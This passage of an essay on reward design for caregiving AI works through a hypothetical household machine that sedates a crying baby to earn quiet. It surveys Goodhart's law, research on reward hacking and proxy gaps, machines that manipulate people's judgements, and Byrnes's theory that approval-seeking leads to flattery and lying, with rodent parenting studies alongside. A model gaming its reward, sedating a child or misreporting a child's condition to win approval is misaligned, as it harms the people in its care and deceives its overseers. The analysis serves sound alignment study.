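By then Hibbard had changed his design. In 2004 he had proposed two learning processes. One would learn to recognize people and their happiness, and its reward would be people's agreement. The other would learn how to behave, and its reward would be the happiness that the first process recognized. The machine would keep learning, and people could correct it if it mistook stupor for contentment. Yudkowsky replied that this moved the problem up a level, since the machine could now build tiny loudspeakers that voiced agreement. The household machine could get agreement without loudspeakers, because after a year of tranquillizer the grandfather would tell it that he was happy.

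Robin Lee Powell, also on the mailing list, objected that a machine might find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied on 8 June 2006 by citing his 2005 paper *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, which asks for expressions of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. Powell answered that a pleasure centre left on permanently *is* long-term satisfaction. Hibbard said that most people would not recognize it as such, because they think of a satisfied person as someone who is active and loved and has meaningful work and curious conversation. He expected the machine to share that judgement.

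This is an improvement. In philosophical terms, Hibbard had moved from something like hedonism to something like an objective list theory of wellbeing. A machine that scored the grandfather on his friendships would have a reason to stop tranquillizing him. But it would still observe only signs of friendship, and Hibbard had not said how to stop it from faking them.

Another of his conditions would do harm in the nursery. He wanted the machine to weigh unhappiness more heavily than happiness, so that it would help the people who needed it most. But if a cure takes two miserable days and a sedative takes ten minutes, the extra weight makes the sedative more attractive.

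### Loosemore's nanny

Richard Loosemore later took Hibbard's side in response to a similar scenario. The psychologist Gary Marcus had imagined an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximize pleasure, that put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* calls this machine the Maverick Nanny and argues that it is incoherent. A superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches incomplete. If everybody protested against the drip, it would have overwhelming evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. It could carry on only by treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. Loosemore adds that a machine with this habit would have ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

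One reader replied that programmers might write a rule for benevolence, B001, that doesn't match what they mean by the word. The machine would then maximize B001. It might well notice the discrepancy, but it would have no reason to act on it. Loosemore complained that this merely repeated the position he was attacking.

The reader was right about the main point. When the household machine predicts that a sedative will bring quiet, the prediction comes true. If the machine knows it is fallible, it has a reason to check its predictions, but not to aim at something other than quiet. The family's protests count as evidence of error only if the machine already aims at what the family meant.

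Loosemore is more convincing when he describes how engineers could build that in, by writing code that stops any plan that conflicts with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had granted that this was a good idea, but worried that a machine built to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would not consult them first. This is a fair reply, because a rule to ask first differs from a goal of getting approval, and engineers can give the rule priority. He therefore shows that the dopamine drip depends on a particular design, but not that intelligence alone would prevent it. The check protects the girl only if the machine submits its plans and describes them honestly. If approval helps the machine reach its goal, it has an incentive to describe the sedative as "something to help her settle".

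### Nine and a half out of ten

An example with invented numbers can show why the machine would choose the sedative, and which repairs would change that choice. Suppose a microphone rates the girl's calm from 0 to 10 each day. If the machine gets her infection treated, the reading is 3 for the two days the medicine takes to work, then 9 every day after that, because a healthy baby still cries now and then. If the machine sedates her instead, the reading is 9.5 every day. Her wellbeing on the same scale equals the reading if she is treated, but is only 2 if she is sedated, because her ear is still infected and she is too drowsy to play.

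Over *n* days, where *n* is at least 2, the readings total 3 + 3 + 9(*n* − 2), or 9*n* − 12, under treatment and 9.5*n* under sedation.

| Days | Total readings, treated | Total readings, sedated | Total wellbeing, treated | Total wellbeing, sedated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 19 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 51 | 66.5 | 51 | 14 |
| 30 | 258 | 285 | 258 | 60 |
| 365 | 3,273 | 3,467.5 | 3,273 | 730 |

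Treatment is better for the girl from the first day, but sedation earns more reward over every period. Its lead after *n* days is 0.5*n* + 12, so a machine that plans further ahead has a stronger reason to sedate her. This partly answers Hibbard's appeal to the long term, but it depends on a drugged baby being quieter than a healthy one. If a healthy girl's reading were 9.8, treatment would overtake sedation on day 46. Planning further ahead helps when health eventually produces a better signal than the shortcut, which seems unlikely when the signal is crying.

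Engineers might cap the machine's credit at a reading of 9. A set-point works on the same principle. Sedation then earns 9*n* and still leads treatment by 12 points. The cap removes the reward for making the girl quieter than a healthy baby, but sedation still gets her to 9 two days sooner. A cap of 3 would produce a tie, but if the girl's reading were also 3 when nobody did anything, the machine would have no reason to prefer treatment to doing nothing. Hibbard's extra weight on unhappiness increases sedation's lead. If each point below 5 counts double, treatment loses another 4 points and sedation loses none.

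Adding a second signal helps only if it is the right one. Suppose a camera also scores how relaxed the girl's face is, and the sedative relaxes it just as it quiets her, so that the camera's scores match the microphone's. The total is now 18*n* − 24 for treatment and 19*n* for sedation, which doubles sedation's lead and the machine's incentive to sedate her. An engineer may mistake the agreement between the two instruments for independent confirmation, when both are responding to the same drug.

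The second signal could be the condition of her eardrum, which a nurse scores through an otoscope. The score goes 3, 3, 9 under treatment and stays at 2 under sedation, assuming the infection does not clear up by itself. Sedation now earns 11.5*n*, and treatment beats it over any period of four days or more. After a week, treatment has earned 102 and sedation 80.5. But the machine can earn more than either by giving the medicine and the sedative together. The eardrum then scores as well as under treatment and the microphone still reads 9.5, for a total of 18.5*n* − 12. That beats treatment alone by 0.5*n* + 12, the same lead that sedation had before the eardrum signal was added. The eardrum signal therefore protects her ear but no other part of her wellbeing.

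To stop the machine from sedating the girl, the engineers need a signal that the sedative lowers. They might measure how much she reaches, babbles and looks about, which scores 3, 3 and 9 on the three days without the sedative and 2 with it. If the machine can choose each day whether to sedate her, it will still do so on the two bad days, when calm and alertness together score 11.5 with the drug and 6 without. It will stop on the third day, when the combined score without the drug is 18. In the model, she loses one point of wellbeing on each of the two bad days, which is a much smaller failure than sedating her throughout infancy.

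The machine may still keep the girl drugged if the engineers get the weights wrong. If alertness counts for only a twentieth as much as calm, a healthy, alert day scores 9.45 and a drugged one 9.6, so the machine drugs her even though it is rewarded for alertness and measures it perfectly. A machine with more options might also find an easy way to raise the alertness score, perhaps by dangling a toy just out of her reach all day.

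### How general the failure is

This is one form of Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In a regressional case, the machine copies whatever preceded the quietest night of the month, but the nights that follow will be less quiet because that night was partly luck. An extremal case arises because quiet goes with comfort only within the ordinary range, and a baby who makes no sound may need emergency care. The sedative is mainly a causal case, because it produces quiet without the comfort that normally causes quiet. In an adversarial case, somebody games a measure that another person relies on, as when a nursery drugs its babies before an inspection.

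The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the *proxy gap* as the true reward minus the reward the machine receives. In the nursery, the gap is zero on every day of treatment and −7.5 on every day of sedation. Engineers who tested the machine in a house without sedatives would therefore measure no gap.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a much more general result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's reward depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its reward has fallen to its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something that earns reward, so the state would not be final. In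 the same way, the household machine can trade the girl's alertness for quiet as long as she has any alertness left.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The value of the site is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and community wellbeing at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. A machine rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises them and at first improves the site, so the early results would please its designers. The total peaks at 20, the highest possible, when all four stand at 5. But the machine keeps raising revenue and engagement. If the attributes can't fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, and the total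 drops to 14.1. The machine's own reward rises throughout, from 4 to 10 to 14.1.

A missing attribute does not always lead to disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person ends up arbitrarily badly off when two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. If the machine could keep the girl quiet without taking anything from her, ignoring her alertness would do her no harm.

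They also examine two remedies. The robot could hold all the missing attributes constant, which works in theory but requires it to protect things that nobody has listed. This suits an infant badly, because a machine that held her abilities constant would keep her from learning to crawl. Alternatively, a person could inspect the results at short intervals and change the reward to whatever matters most at that moment. This guarantees improvement until the most important attributes matter equally, provided that the robot wastes no resources, does not change things too fast and does not interfere with the person's decisions. The person must also be able to see everything that matters. The girl's parents might manage this if they came home every evening and checked her carefully.

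Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only rewards that leave something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when maximizing a proxy does harm and suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory at all. He also points out that a reward can include everything that matters and still be too simple. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this second point in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and prove that such a reward can still lead to a very bad outcome if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rate. This can happen whenever no attribute of the bad outcome can improve unless another gets worse. The outcome in which the girl is healthy but drugged meets this condition, because nothing else in the model makes her as quiet, and the weight of a twentieth was enough to make the machine choose it.

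Careful testing does not remove the danger. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which can be set in four ways. The machine agrees with its owners about three of them but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. In a larger world, it could agree about all but one of a million states and still aim for the worst. Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such rewards exist. They expect the most natural rewards that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people, and they do not estimate how often training would produce a catastrophic one. Yudkowsky's argument about sorting images has the same limitation. The sedative is more worrying than an exception invented for a proof, because it is in the cabinet and reliably stops the crying.

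How hard the machine searches also matters. Most ordinary ways to calm a baby, such as feeding or rocking her, also do her good, so a machine that tries half a dozen of them will probably help her. A machine that searches through thousands of possible actions is more likely to find the rare one that scores very high for the wrong reason. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that strong optimization stays useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong optimization becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover only certain families of probability distributions, but they explain why a measure can work well for years and fail after an upgrade.

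*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that a sufficiently capable machine will cause a catastrophe by maximizing its reward unless engineers specify that reward in astronomical detail. It also concludes that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently constrained machine with an imperfect reward can still improve on the present. For example, a robot rewarded only for quiet might still be a decent nursemaid if it can rock, feed and sing but cannot open the medicine cabinet.

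Rewarding a step towards the goal can also go wrong. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a machine gets a large reward for reaching its final goal and a small one for reaching a useful halfway point. After reaching the final goal, it must spend a long time in a state that gives little reward, so its average reward is higher if it stays at the halfway point permanently. Engineers might make this mistake if they gave the machine a small reward for soothing the girl, because soothing helps her learn to settle herself. Once she had learned, the machine would have no more soothing to do, so it would get more reward if she never learned.

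### When the person's own verdict changes

In all these models, the value of an outcome stays the same whatever the machine does. The girl's wellbeing under sedation is 2 on the first day and still 2 a year later. Her grandfather is a harder case, because the tranquillizer changes how he judges his own life. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies machines that can alter the judgements their reward depends on.

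Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is Bob, whom a machine can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob rates this −100 before he is converted and +100 at every step afterwards, because by then he likes it. If the machine adds up his ratings as he gives them, it is ahead after three steps, so by that measure it should always convert him. The grandfather would rate the tea in much the same way, objecting strongly on the first day and feeling content every day after. Carroll and colleagues show that, under fairly weak conditions, a machine that adds up current ratings over a long enough period will always have some incentive to influence people. Shortening the period removes some of these incentives but can create others.

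The obvious repair, judging everything by the person's opinions at the start, would make the machine leave Bob alone, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had been one when it arrived. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a troubled man wants at the outset and keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he might otherwise have questioned. The rule would be absurd for the girl, because it would bind her carer for years to what she wanted at five months. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whether to use the earlier person's judgement, the later person's or some combination, and find faults in all of them. Some permit influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that the machine may do nothing in many situations.

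They also notice that a very different case can produce the same ratings. Suppose the machine persuades the grandfather to see a grief counsellor. He hates the idea at first and is glad of it ever after, so he rates it −100 once and then +100, as he might rate the tea. An engineer who wants the machine to suggest the counsellor but not the tea must give it information about how each one changes the grandfather's mind.

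## Brain theory and animal experiments on the drive to care

Hibbard did not explain how a baby's love of warmth and milk turns into a richer love of its mother. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the research organization Astera, has a detailed hypothesis. He wants to know how engineers should reward a "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical machine that would learn the way he thinks the human brain does. His theory predicts that an inborn drive can make one person care about another, but that the same drive can also lead someone to put a tranquillizer in another person's tea. Biologists have found some of the nerve cells that make mice look after their young, but these are not the cells in Byrnes's theory, which remains a conjecture.

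### Reward for how someone seems

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from learned desires. Innate drives are circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that send out reward. People probably have dozens of them, for hunger, pain and so on. Desires form when an idea is active just before a reward. The idea starts to seem good in itself, but keeps its appeal only while it still predicts reward. An infant whose mother feeds her would come to want her mother in this way. But if milk were the only reward, she would lose interest in her mother once she could feed herself. Lasting love therefore needs a drive whose reward depends on the other person.

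Such a drive has to work when the other person is out of sight, and Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how it could. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for a spider hidden somewhere under the bed. If the brain sent out a punishment signal only at the sight of a spider, a frightened man could stop the signal by closing his eyes, and he would learn that this is a good way to deal with spiders. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this because the reward circuit responds to resemblance. Thinking about a hidden spider has much in common with seeing one, so the thought alone sets off a real punishment signal, and the man keeps treating the hidden spider as bad.

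In the same way, a belief about an absent friend could produce reward. A woman who hears by telephone that her friend is out of hospital is pleased, although she has not seen her friend smile. This would be an improvement on the household machine, which gets its reward from a microphone and can avoid hearing distress by unplugging it. With the microphone unplugged, a machine built to Byrnes's design would still get negative reward from believing that the girl was in pain.

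Byrnes thinks a single circuit produces several kinds of social reward, depending on whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about oneself. He would leave the rewards that concern enemies out of a machine. *Sympathy Reward* is the pleasure or displeasure of believing that a friend feels good or bad. *Approval Reward* is the pleasure or displeasure that comes from a friend's feelings about oneself. In a comment under the sequel, *Social drives 2* (2025), he admits that, as far as he knows, scientists have not identified the cells that would register friend or enemy. He guesses that they are among the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied.

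### Looking away, and the drugged drink

Sympathy Reward follows how the other person seems to be doing, which may differ from how he is. A carer with only this reward might sit with the grandfather while he asks about the door, losing 5 points for every minute he is anxious. If she finds and pays the unpaid bill, which takes an hour, she loses 300 points before he calms down. If she goes into the next room and thinks about something else, the loss stops at once. She will learn to leave the room because learning strengthens whatever came before the relief.

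Her reward depends on what she believes, so besides leaving the room she must stop thinking about him or change how she thinks about him. According to Byrnes, people do this by ceasing to see the sufferer as a person, or by deciding that he is an enemy, does not matter much, or is really fine. Byrnes is puzzled that anybody ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that Approval Reward is part of the answer, because it is pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate. Anxiety can also hold a person's attention against her will, and people have other social drives, including love.

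A machine with only Sympathy Reward might therefore learn to classify the girl's cries as ordinary fussing. The reward itself would train the machine to make this error, so a better microphone would not fix it, even though it would look like an accidental misreading of the signal.

The same drive can make a carer do too much. Sympathy Reward rises with how good the other person seems to feel, and it has no term for what that person wants or can do. Byrnes concludes that it gives people some motive to put the unhappy into experience machines against their expressed wishes, to interrupt struggles that they find meaningful, and to slip a magical antidepressant, if one existed, into their drinks. He gives lobotomies as a historical example. Sympathy Reward therefore pulls a carer towards hedonism in the philosophical sense, and so towards supplying real pleasure by the most direct means.

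Most people do not drug their friends, and Byrnes thinks this is because Approval Reward usually wins. *Social drives 2* suggests how it could win even when nobody is watching. A person who does something admirable can imagine other people's admiration and immediately get a weaker version of the reward that real admiration would bring. Byrnes guesses that people think about how they look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, and he thinks that pride is what this feels like when it goes well. On this account, a carer about to drug the grandfather would imagine his daughter seeing her do it and feel ashamed.

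Byrnes offers this as an interpretation of everyday life and gives no measurements. If he is right, the protection depends on whom the carer admires and what those people think. Byrnes says Approval Reward makes people follow the norms of their friends and idols, which might favour honesty, ruthlessness or wearing baggy jeans. Among doctors who admired lobotomy, Approval Reward would presumably have encouraged the operation, as sympathy would.

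### Approval as one more signal

A carer can observe and influence approval, so a machine could game it as it games quiet. The grandfather approves of the machine after his year of tea. The girl's parents would approve of it too if it told them every evening that she had had a lovely day, even if she hadn't. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes attributes sugar-coating, lying and sycophancy to Approval Reward, as well as the desire to help.

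In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he thinks Sympathy Reward alone would lead a superintelligent machine to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He also thinks a machine that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, while one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them. He puts his hope in pride instead, which he debates in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

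The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A machine far more powerful than its victims could make plans in which getting caught was inconceivable, and then nothing would hold it back. The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody is tempted to brainwash a cartoon character into liking him, because it has no mind to change. Byrnes also notices that he dislikes lying even to people who would not much mind, and that he does not mind annoying people when he is confident that he is right. He therefore seems to be protecting his image of himself as honest as well as his reputation. The pessimist replies that such pride has to be renewed by real approval and real shame, and that people with unchecked power over others often start behaving badly. Byrnes ends up thinking that some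 such motives would survive a great imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of set-up.

He distinguishes two ways a machine might come to take pride in honesty. One is that engineers could make it care about the approval of some good person, whom he calls Hugh. But every occasion on which Hugh approves will involve him expressing approval, and not all of them will involve honesty. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts at once to how the machine comes across. As in Yudkowsky's problem with the smiling faces, the training examples fit both the lesson the engineers intended and an easier one.

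Byrnes prefers to start from something the machine innately enjoys. A man who loves wine, for example, will admire others who love it and then take pride in being a connoisseur himself. Byrnes hopes that an innate dislike of confusion could grow into pride in honesty in the same way. He also says that everyone learns from experience that compassionate people are good to have around, and that this turns into pride in being compassionate. A machine that never needed anybody's help would not have that experience, so its engineers would have to find a substitute.

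Even a machine with the right kind of pride would face a dilemma that Byrnes has not solved. If the family keeps correcting the household machine's sense of what is good, then by Goodhart's law the machine will eventually come across some new drug or device that the family praises but should not. If the family stops correcting it, the sense of goodness it formed while caring for a baby has to serve for a ten-year-old in a changed world. Byrnes finds both choices intuitively unacceptable but leans towards continued correction, since people already live that way.

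He is more hopeful about the balance between sympathy and the other motives. An extremely strong Sympathy Reward leads to the heroin drips and an extremely weak one does nothing, so his optimist expects a range of useful strengths in between. As the pessimist says, this argument is not conclusive. The weakest sympathy that gets the machine to attend to the girl might already be strong enough to make it sedate her, and nobody knows the right setting.

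Byrnes sees little use in giving machines love as well as sympathy and approval. He accepts that love has its own circuit in the brain, but he thinks an engineer would learn nothing interestingly different by studying it. If he is right, the maternal instinct that Hinton proposes for machines would add little.

### Empathy without a special drive

Beren Millidge thinks a sympathetic machine might not need a special circuit. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, an essay he describes as pretty speculative, he argues that empathy follows from the way mammals learn. The cortex builds a rich model of the world, while the brain's basic rewards are few and simple. An animal can't try every situation to find out how rewarding it is, so it learns a *reward model*, which estimates the reward of a new situation from its likeness to familiar ones. Storing separate concepts of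 my pain and yours would be wasteful, so the brain represents them similarly. Once the reward model has learned that my pain is bad, it therefore responds to yours as well.

Millidge predicts that animals should feel more empathy for those who resemble them, and that nearly all mammals should show some. He supports this with experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. He also distinguishes empathy from understanding, because an ideal calculating agent could predict exactly how much something would distress a person without being moved by it.

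Byrnes objected in the comments. If seeing you eat chocolate makes my brain predict a reward, the prediction is wrong, because I taste nothing. Learning should correct it until I feel nothing when I watch you eat. Yet adults do feel for one another, so something must protect the response from correction, and Byrnes suspects a mechanism that detects when a thought is about somebody else. Millidge replied that much of this loss does happen, because people grow less sensitive with age and exposure. Where the response survives, he thinks other parts of the brain have put it to use, for example by rewarding it when it concerns a friend and reversing it when it concerns an enemy. His view is then close to Byrnes's, since both require circuitry that controls the response to another person's pain.

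Millidge's theory is not very reassuring about the household machine. The machine has never had an ear, so it may not represent the girl's earache as anything like a state of its own. Millidge agrees that a machine's different body and experience make empathy less likely, and that almost any proxy of this kind would break down under strong enough optimization. He hopes engineers could find the natural response and strengthen it. But even strong empathy of this sort would be distress at the girl's distress, and the machine could relieve its own distress by looking away or sedating her.

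### Cells that switch parenting on

Experiments on rodents provide firmer evidence, although they concern parenting and not sympathy in general. Virgin male mice typically attack pups, whereas fathers care for them. Both have the learning machinery that Millidge describes, so that machinery alone doesn't make a male care for pups. (Millidge allows that evolution can suppress empathy in some situations, so the mice do not refute him.)

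Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, studied virgin male mice with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal system, which detects chemical signals from other animals. These males looked after pups instead of attacking them, so virgin males must have a capacity for care that a scent normally suppresses. The team then found a group of cells in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus, that become active when either sex is parenting. The cells contain galanin, a small protein that nerve cells use as a signal. According to the review *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, destroying these cells severely impaired parenting in both sexes. Activating them in virgin males by optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells respond to light, suppressed the attacks.

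Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, asked how one group of brain cells could organize so many kinds of behaviour. They recorded the cells' activity in mice: four mothers, three virgin females and five fathers. The cells were active when a mouse sniffed, groomed or carried a pup, but barely responded when it met another adult. They were also quiet while the mouse built a nest or crouched over the pups, so they do not account for everything a parent does. The researchers found that the group consists of largely separate pools, each connected to a different part of the brain.

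The team stimulated these pools one at a time, in about ten mice of each sex. To measure how hard a mouse would try to reach pups, the researchers counted how often it climbed over a barrier between them. One pool connects to a midbrain region that helps control movement. Stimulating it made virgin males attack pups less (p = 0.0034) and made both sexes groom them more, but did not make either sex climb more often. Another pool connects to the ventral tegmental area, a centre of the brain's reward system. Stimulating that one made both sexes climb more often (p = 0.0089 for females and 0.0056 for males) but did not change how they treated the pups, and virgin males still attacked them after climbing over. Stimulating a pool connected to the medial amygdala changed neither grooming nor climbing but reduced fighting between males. Silencing the grooming pathway in virgin females made them groom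 less, and silencing the reward pathway made them cross the barrier less often.

In mice, the eagerness to reach a pup is separate from the tendency to treat it well. Hinton's list of maternal instincts began with a mother who cannot bear the sound of crying. That instinct would bring a machine to the cot but would not determine what it did there. Kohl and colleagues point out that in natural conditions the reward pathway is active only during parenting, so it took a laser to separate the two. An engineer who builds a drive from separate components would have to connect them deliberately.

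### The same pup, different responses

The same pup can prompt an adult to rescue it or kill it, depending on the state of the adult's brain. According to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*, a parent carries a stray pup back to the nest in response to its scent and ultrasonic calls. But *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that the pup's scent and shape together provoke a virgin male to attack, though neither cue is enough alone.

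Hormones change that state. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* reports that prolactin, a hormone best known for its role in milk production, excited 11 of 13 galanin cells from adult virgin males. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* describes a newer experiment, in which researchers used a drug to activate a group of cells that probably feed into the parenting cells. No pups were present. Among mothers, 48.1 per cent of parenting cells showed signs of activity after the drug, compared with 7.7 per cent after an injection of salt water, with four animals in each group. This shows that the parenting circuit can be activated without the pup that would usually trigger it. It is not quite wireheading, because the experiment did not measure whether the mothers found the activation rewarding.

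Experience also affects how female rodents respond to pups. *Novel aspect of oxytocin neurons mediating parental behavior and aversive burying behavior* says that a virgin female rodent may at first avoid pups placed near her nest and rebuild the nest somewhere else. Kohl and colleagues describe virgin females of laboratory mice as parental from the start, so the response evidently varies. Moving the nest takes the female away from the pups without helping them, but no one knows whether their distress plays a part in the move. Virgin females that live with a mother and her litter start to retrieve pups themselves.

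If a mouse cares for pups the first time she meets them, it can be hard to stop her later. *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* reports that stimulating a different set of hypothalamic cells with a laser made virgin females retrieve fewer pups, more slowly, and spend less time with them in the nest. But this happened only in females whose first session took place with the laser on. If the laser was off in the first session, the female looked after the pups and kept doing so in every later session, even with the laser on. Females that had the laser on in the first session and off in the second still retrieved fewer pups when it was switched on again. This is consistent with Byrnes's theory, in which a drive can teach an animal a desire that outlasts the moment, but the experiment did not test that theory. If machines learn as these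 mice did, a machine that had practised good care before it met a temptation might resist it better than one that met the temptation first.

### Why care wanes

Rodent parents also stop caring for their young. Male mice become protective of pups three weeks after mating, when their own young would be due, and stay so until pups reach the usual age of weaning, about three weeks after birth. Then the urge to kill pups returns, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015). This timing suits the father's reproduction well, but it is a weak indicator of whether any particular pup still needs him.

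Mattson and colleagues (2001) measured a similar decline in mother rats by comparing the appeal of pups with that of cocaine. Each mother learned to associate one chamber with pups and another with an injection of cocaine. The researchers then let her choose between the chambers with neither pups nor drug present. Mothers tended to prefer the pup chamber about a week after giving birth, but the cocaine chamber by about sixteen days. The drive to care can evidently compete with a drug that acts directly on the reward system, at least at the dose these rats received, but it later weakens.

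Over those days, the pups grow fur, open their eyes and begin to walk, so they no longer look, sound or smell like newborns. The mother's hormones also change, and cocaine may become more attractive to her. Researchers could separate some of these causes by giving newborn pups to a mother late in the cycle. If she cared for them as keenly as she had for her own newborns, the decline would probably be due to the older pups' altered cues. If she did not, changes in the mother would be the more likely cause.

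Cues and hormones would explain how care declines. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers offered an explanation of why it does in his 1974 paper on parent-offspring conflict. Suppose that another day of milk raises a pup's chance of surviving to breed by *B*, but delays or weakens the mother's next litter at a cost of *C* surviving young. The mother shares half her genes with each of her offspring, so feeding helps her genes as long as *B*/2 is greater than *C*/2, or simply *B* > *C*. The pup shares all its genes with itself and half with a full sibling, so its genes gain from being fed as long as *B* > *C*/2. When *B* lies between *C*/2 and *C*, natural selection favours mothers who stop feeding and pups who try to go on. With invented numbers, the result looks like this:

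| Age of pup | *B* | *C* | Do the mother's genes gain from feeding? | Do the pup's genes gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.30 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 weeks | 0.08 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| 4 weeks | 0.04 | 0.10 | No | No |

If the next litter has a different father, the siblings share only a quarter of their genes, so the pup's genes gain as long as *B* > *C*/4 and the conflict lasts longer.

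The theory is compatible with the explanations from cues and hormones, since evolution could have used either to make a mother stop caring for her young at about the right time. It fits mice quite well, because a female can conceive again soon after giving birth, and her next litter may arrive around when the current one is weaned. However, the rat experiment does not confirm the theory, because the preference would decline in the same way whatever the evolutionary cause.

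Trivers also concluded that because a pup can't take milk by force, its best way to get more is to seem needier than it is. Selection should then favour pups that exaggerate and parents that see through some of the exaggeration. Byrnes similarly notes that Sympathy Reward gives people an incentive to feel or feign emotions to influence those who care about them. A baby's cry may therefore be partly information and partly persuasion. A machine that treated it as a plain measurement of need would help her too much in some cases, in addition to sedating her in others.

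Care in this model declines roughly as the young become able to manage, because *B* falls as a pup learns to feed itself. This resembles growth-responsiveness, the adjustment of care to growing abilities, and may be why mammalian care seems such a promising model for a machine. But the mother in the model stops for the sake of her other young. A machine has no other young, so *C* is zero, and under the rule *B* > *C* it would keep feeding a child as long as another spoonful did any good. The model also leaves out the possibility that too much help harms the child. An engineer who wanted the machine to step back would have to give *C* a value above zero, most obviously by counting the girl's loss when she gets no chance to do something on her own.

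### An outside check

The signals that guide a mother mouse are no better in principle than the household machine's microphone, but natural selection has shaped her drive. If silence satisfied some mothers' drive, they would neglect pups too cold and weak to call. More of their pups would die, and fewer daughters would inherit the drive. If these mothers raised 10 per cent fewer surviving young than other mothers, and the two types began in equal numbers, those satisfied by silence would make up about half a per cent of all mothers after fifty generations.

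The mother's reward can depend entirely on scent and sound, without her brain tracking survival, because over generations her descendants' survival determines which responses to scent and sound persist. She can quiet a pup without making it healthy, but quieting it does not by itself produce surviving descendants. An engineered drive has not been through anything comparable. Engineers do discard machines that perform badly, but they usually judge performance over weeks and by measures such as complaints or customer ratings, which a machine may be able to influence. To copy natural selection faithfully, they would have to build many machines, let them raise children, wait for the results, and accept that some of the children would come to harm, which would be unethical.

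Natural selection is also a poor guide to wellbeing. It keeps traits that leave more descendants, even if the animals that carry them are anxious and unhappy. It does not weed out male mice that kill other males' pups. It can also remove only drives that failed in the surroundings where the animals lived. Supernormal stimuli, artificial cues that animals prefer to the real thing, show that evolved responses can still be exploited.

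A sedative is an artificial shortcut too, and mammals evolved for well over a hundred million years without sedatives. People have had opium for only a few thousand years, and most parents in that time probably never had a reason to consider giving it to a child. There has therefore been little selection against parents who would drug a crying infant. If most parents still refuse to do it, they probably have other reasons, such as affection for the child, knowledge of what the drug does, or worry that their own mothers would disapprove.

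## Studies of human parents and growing children

Parents have little more evidence of how a child is doing than the household machine has. They hear a cry, look at a face and decide what to do. Psychologists have observed parents doing this since the 1960s, often for hours at a time in the family's home, and have returned later to see how the children were doing. They have argued about whether a parent should respond quickly to every cry, and whether that should change as the child grows. Both questions matter to an engineer who wants a machine to care as good parents do.

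### What Ainsworth meant by sensitivity

The developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth worked with John Bowlby on attachment theory, which holds that infants are disposed to stay close to a protective adult and that the adult's responses shape how securely they come to rely on her. For a study in Baltimore, Ainsworth wrote the *Maternal Sensitivity Scales* (1969), on which observers rated a mother from 1 to 9 after watching her for more than twelve hours. She defined a sensitive mother as one who notices her baby's signals, interprets them accurately, and responds appropriately and promptly. A mother can fail at any of these. She may notice the slightest movement of the baby's mouth but mistake it for a sign of hunger, or know that he wants company but refuse it for fear of spoiling him.

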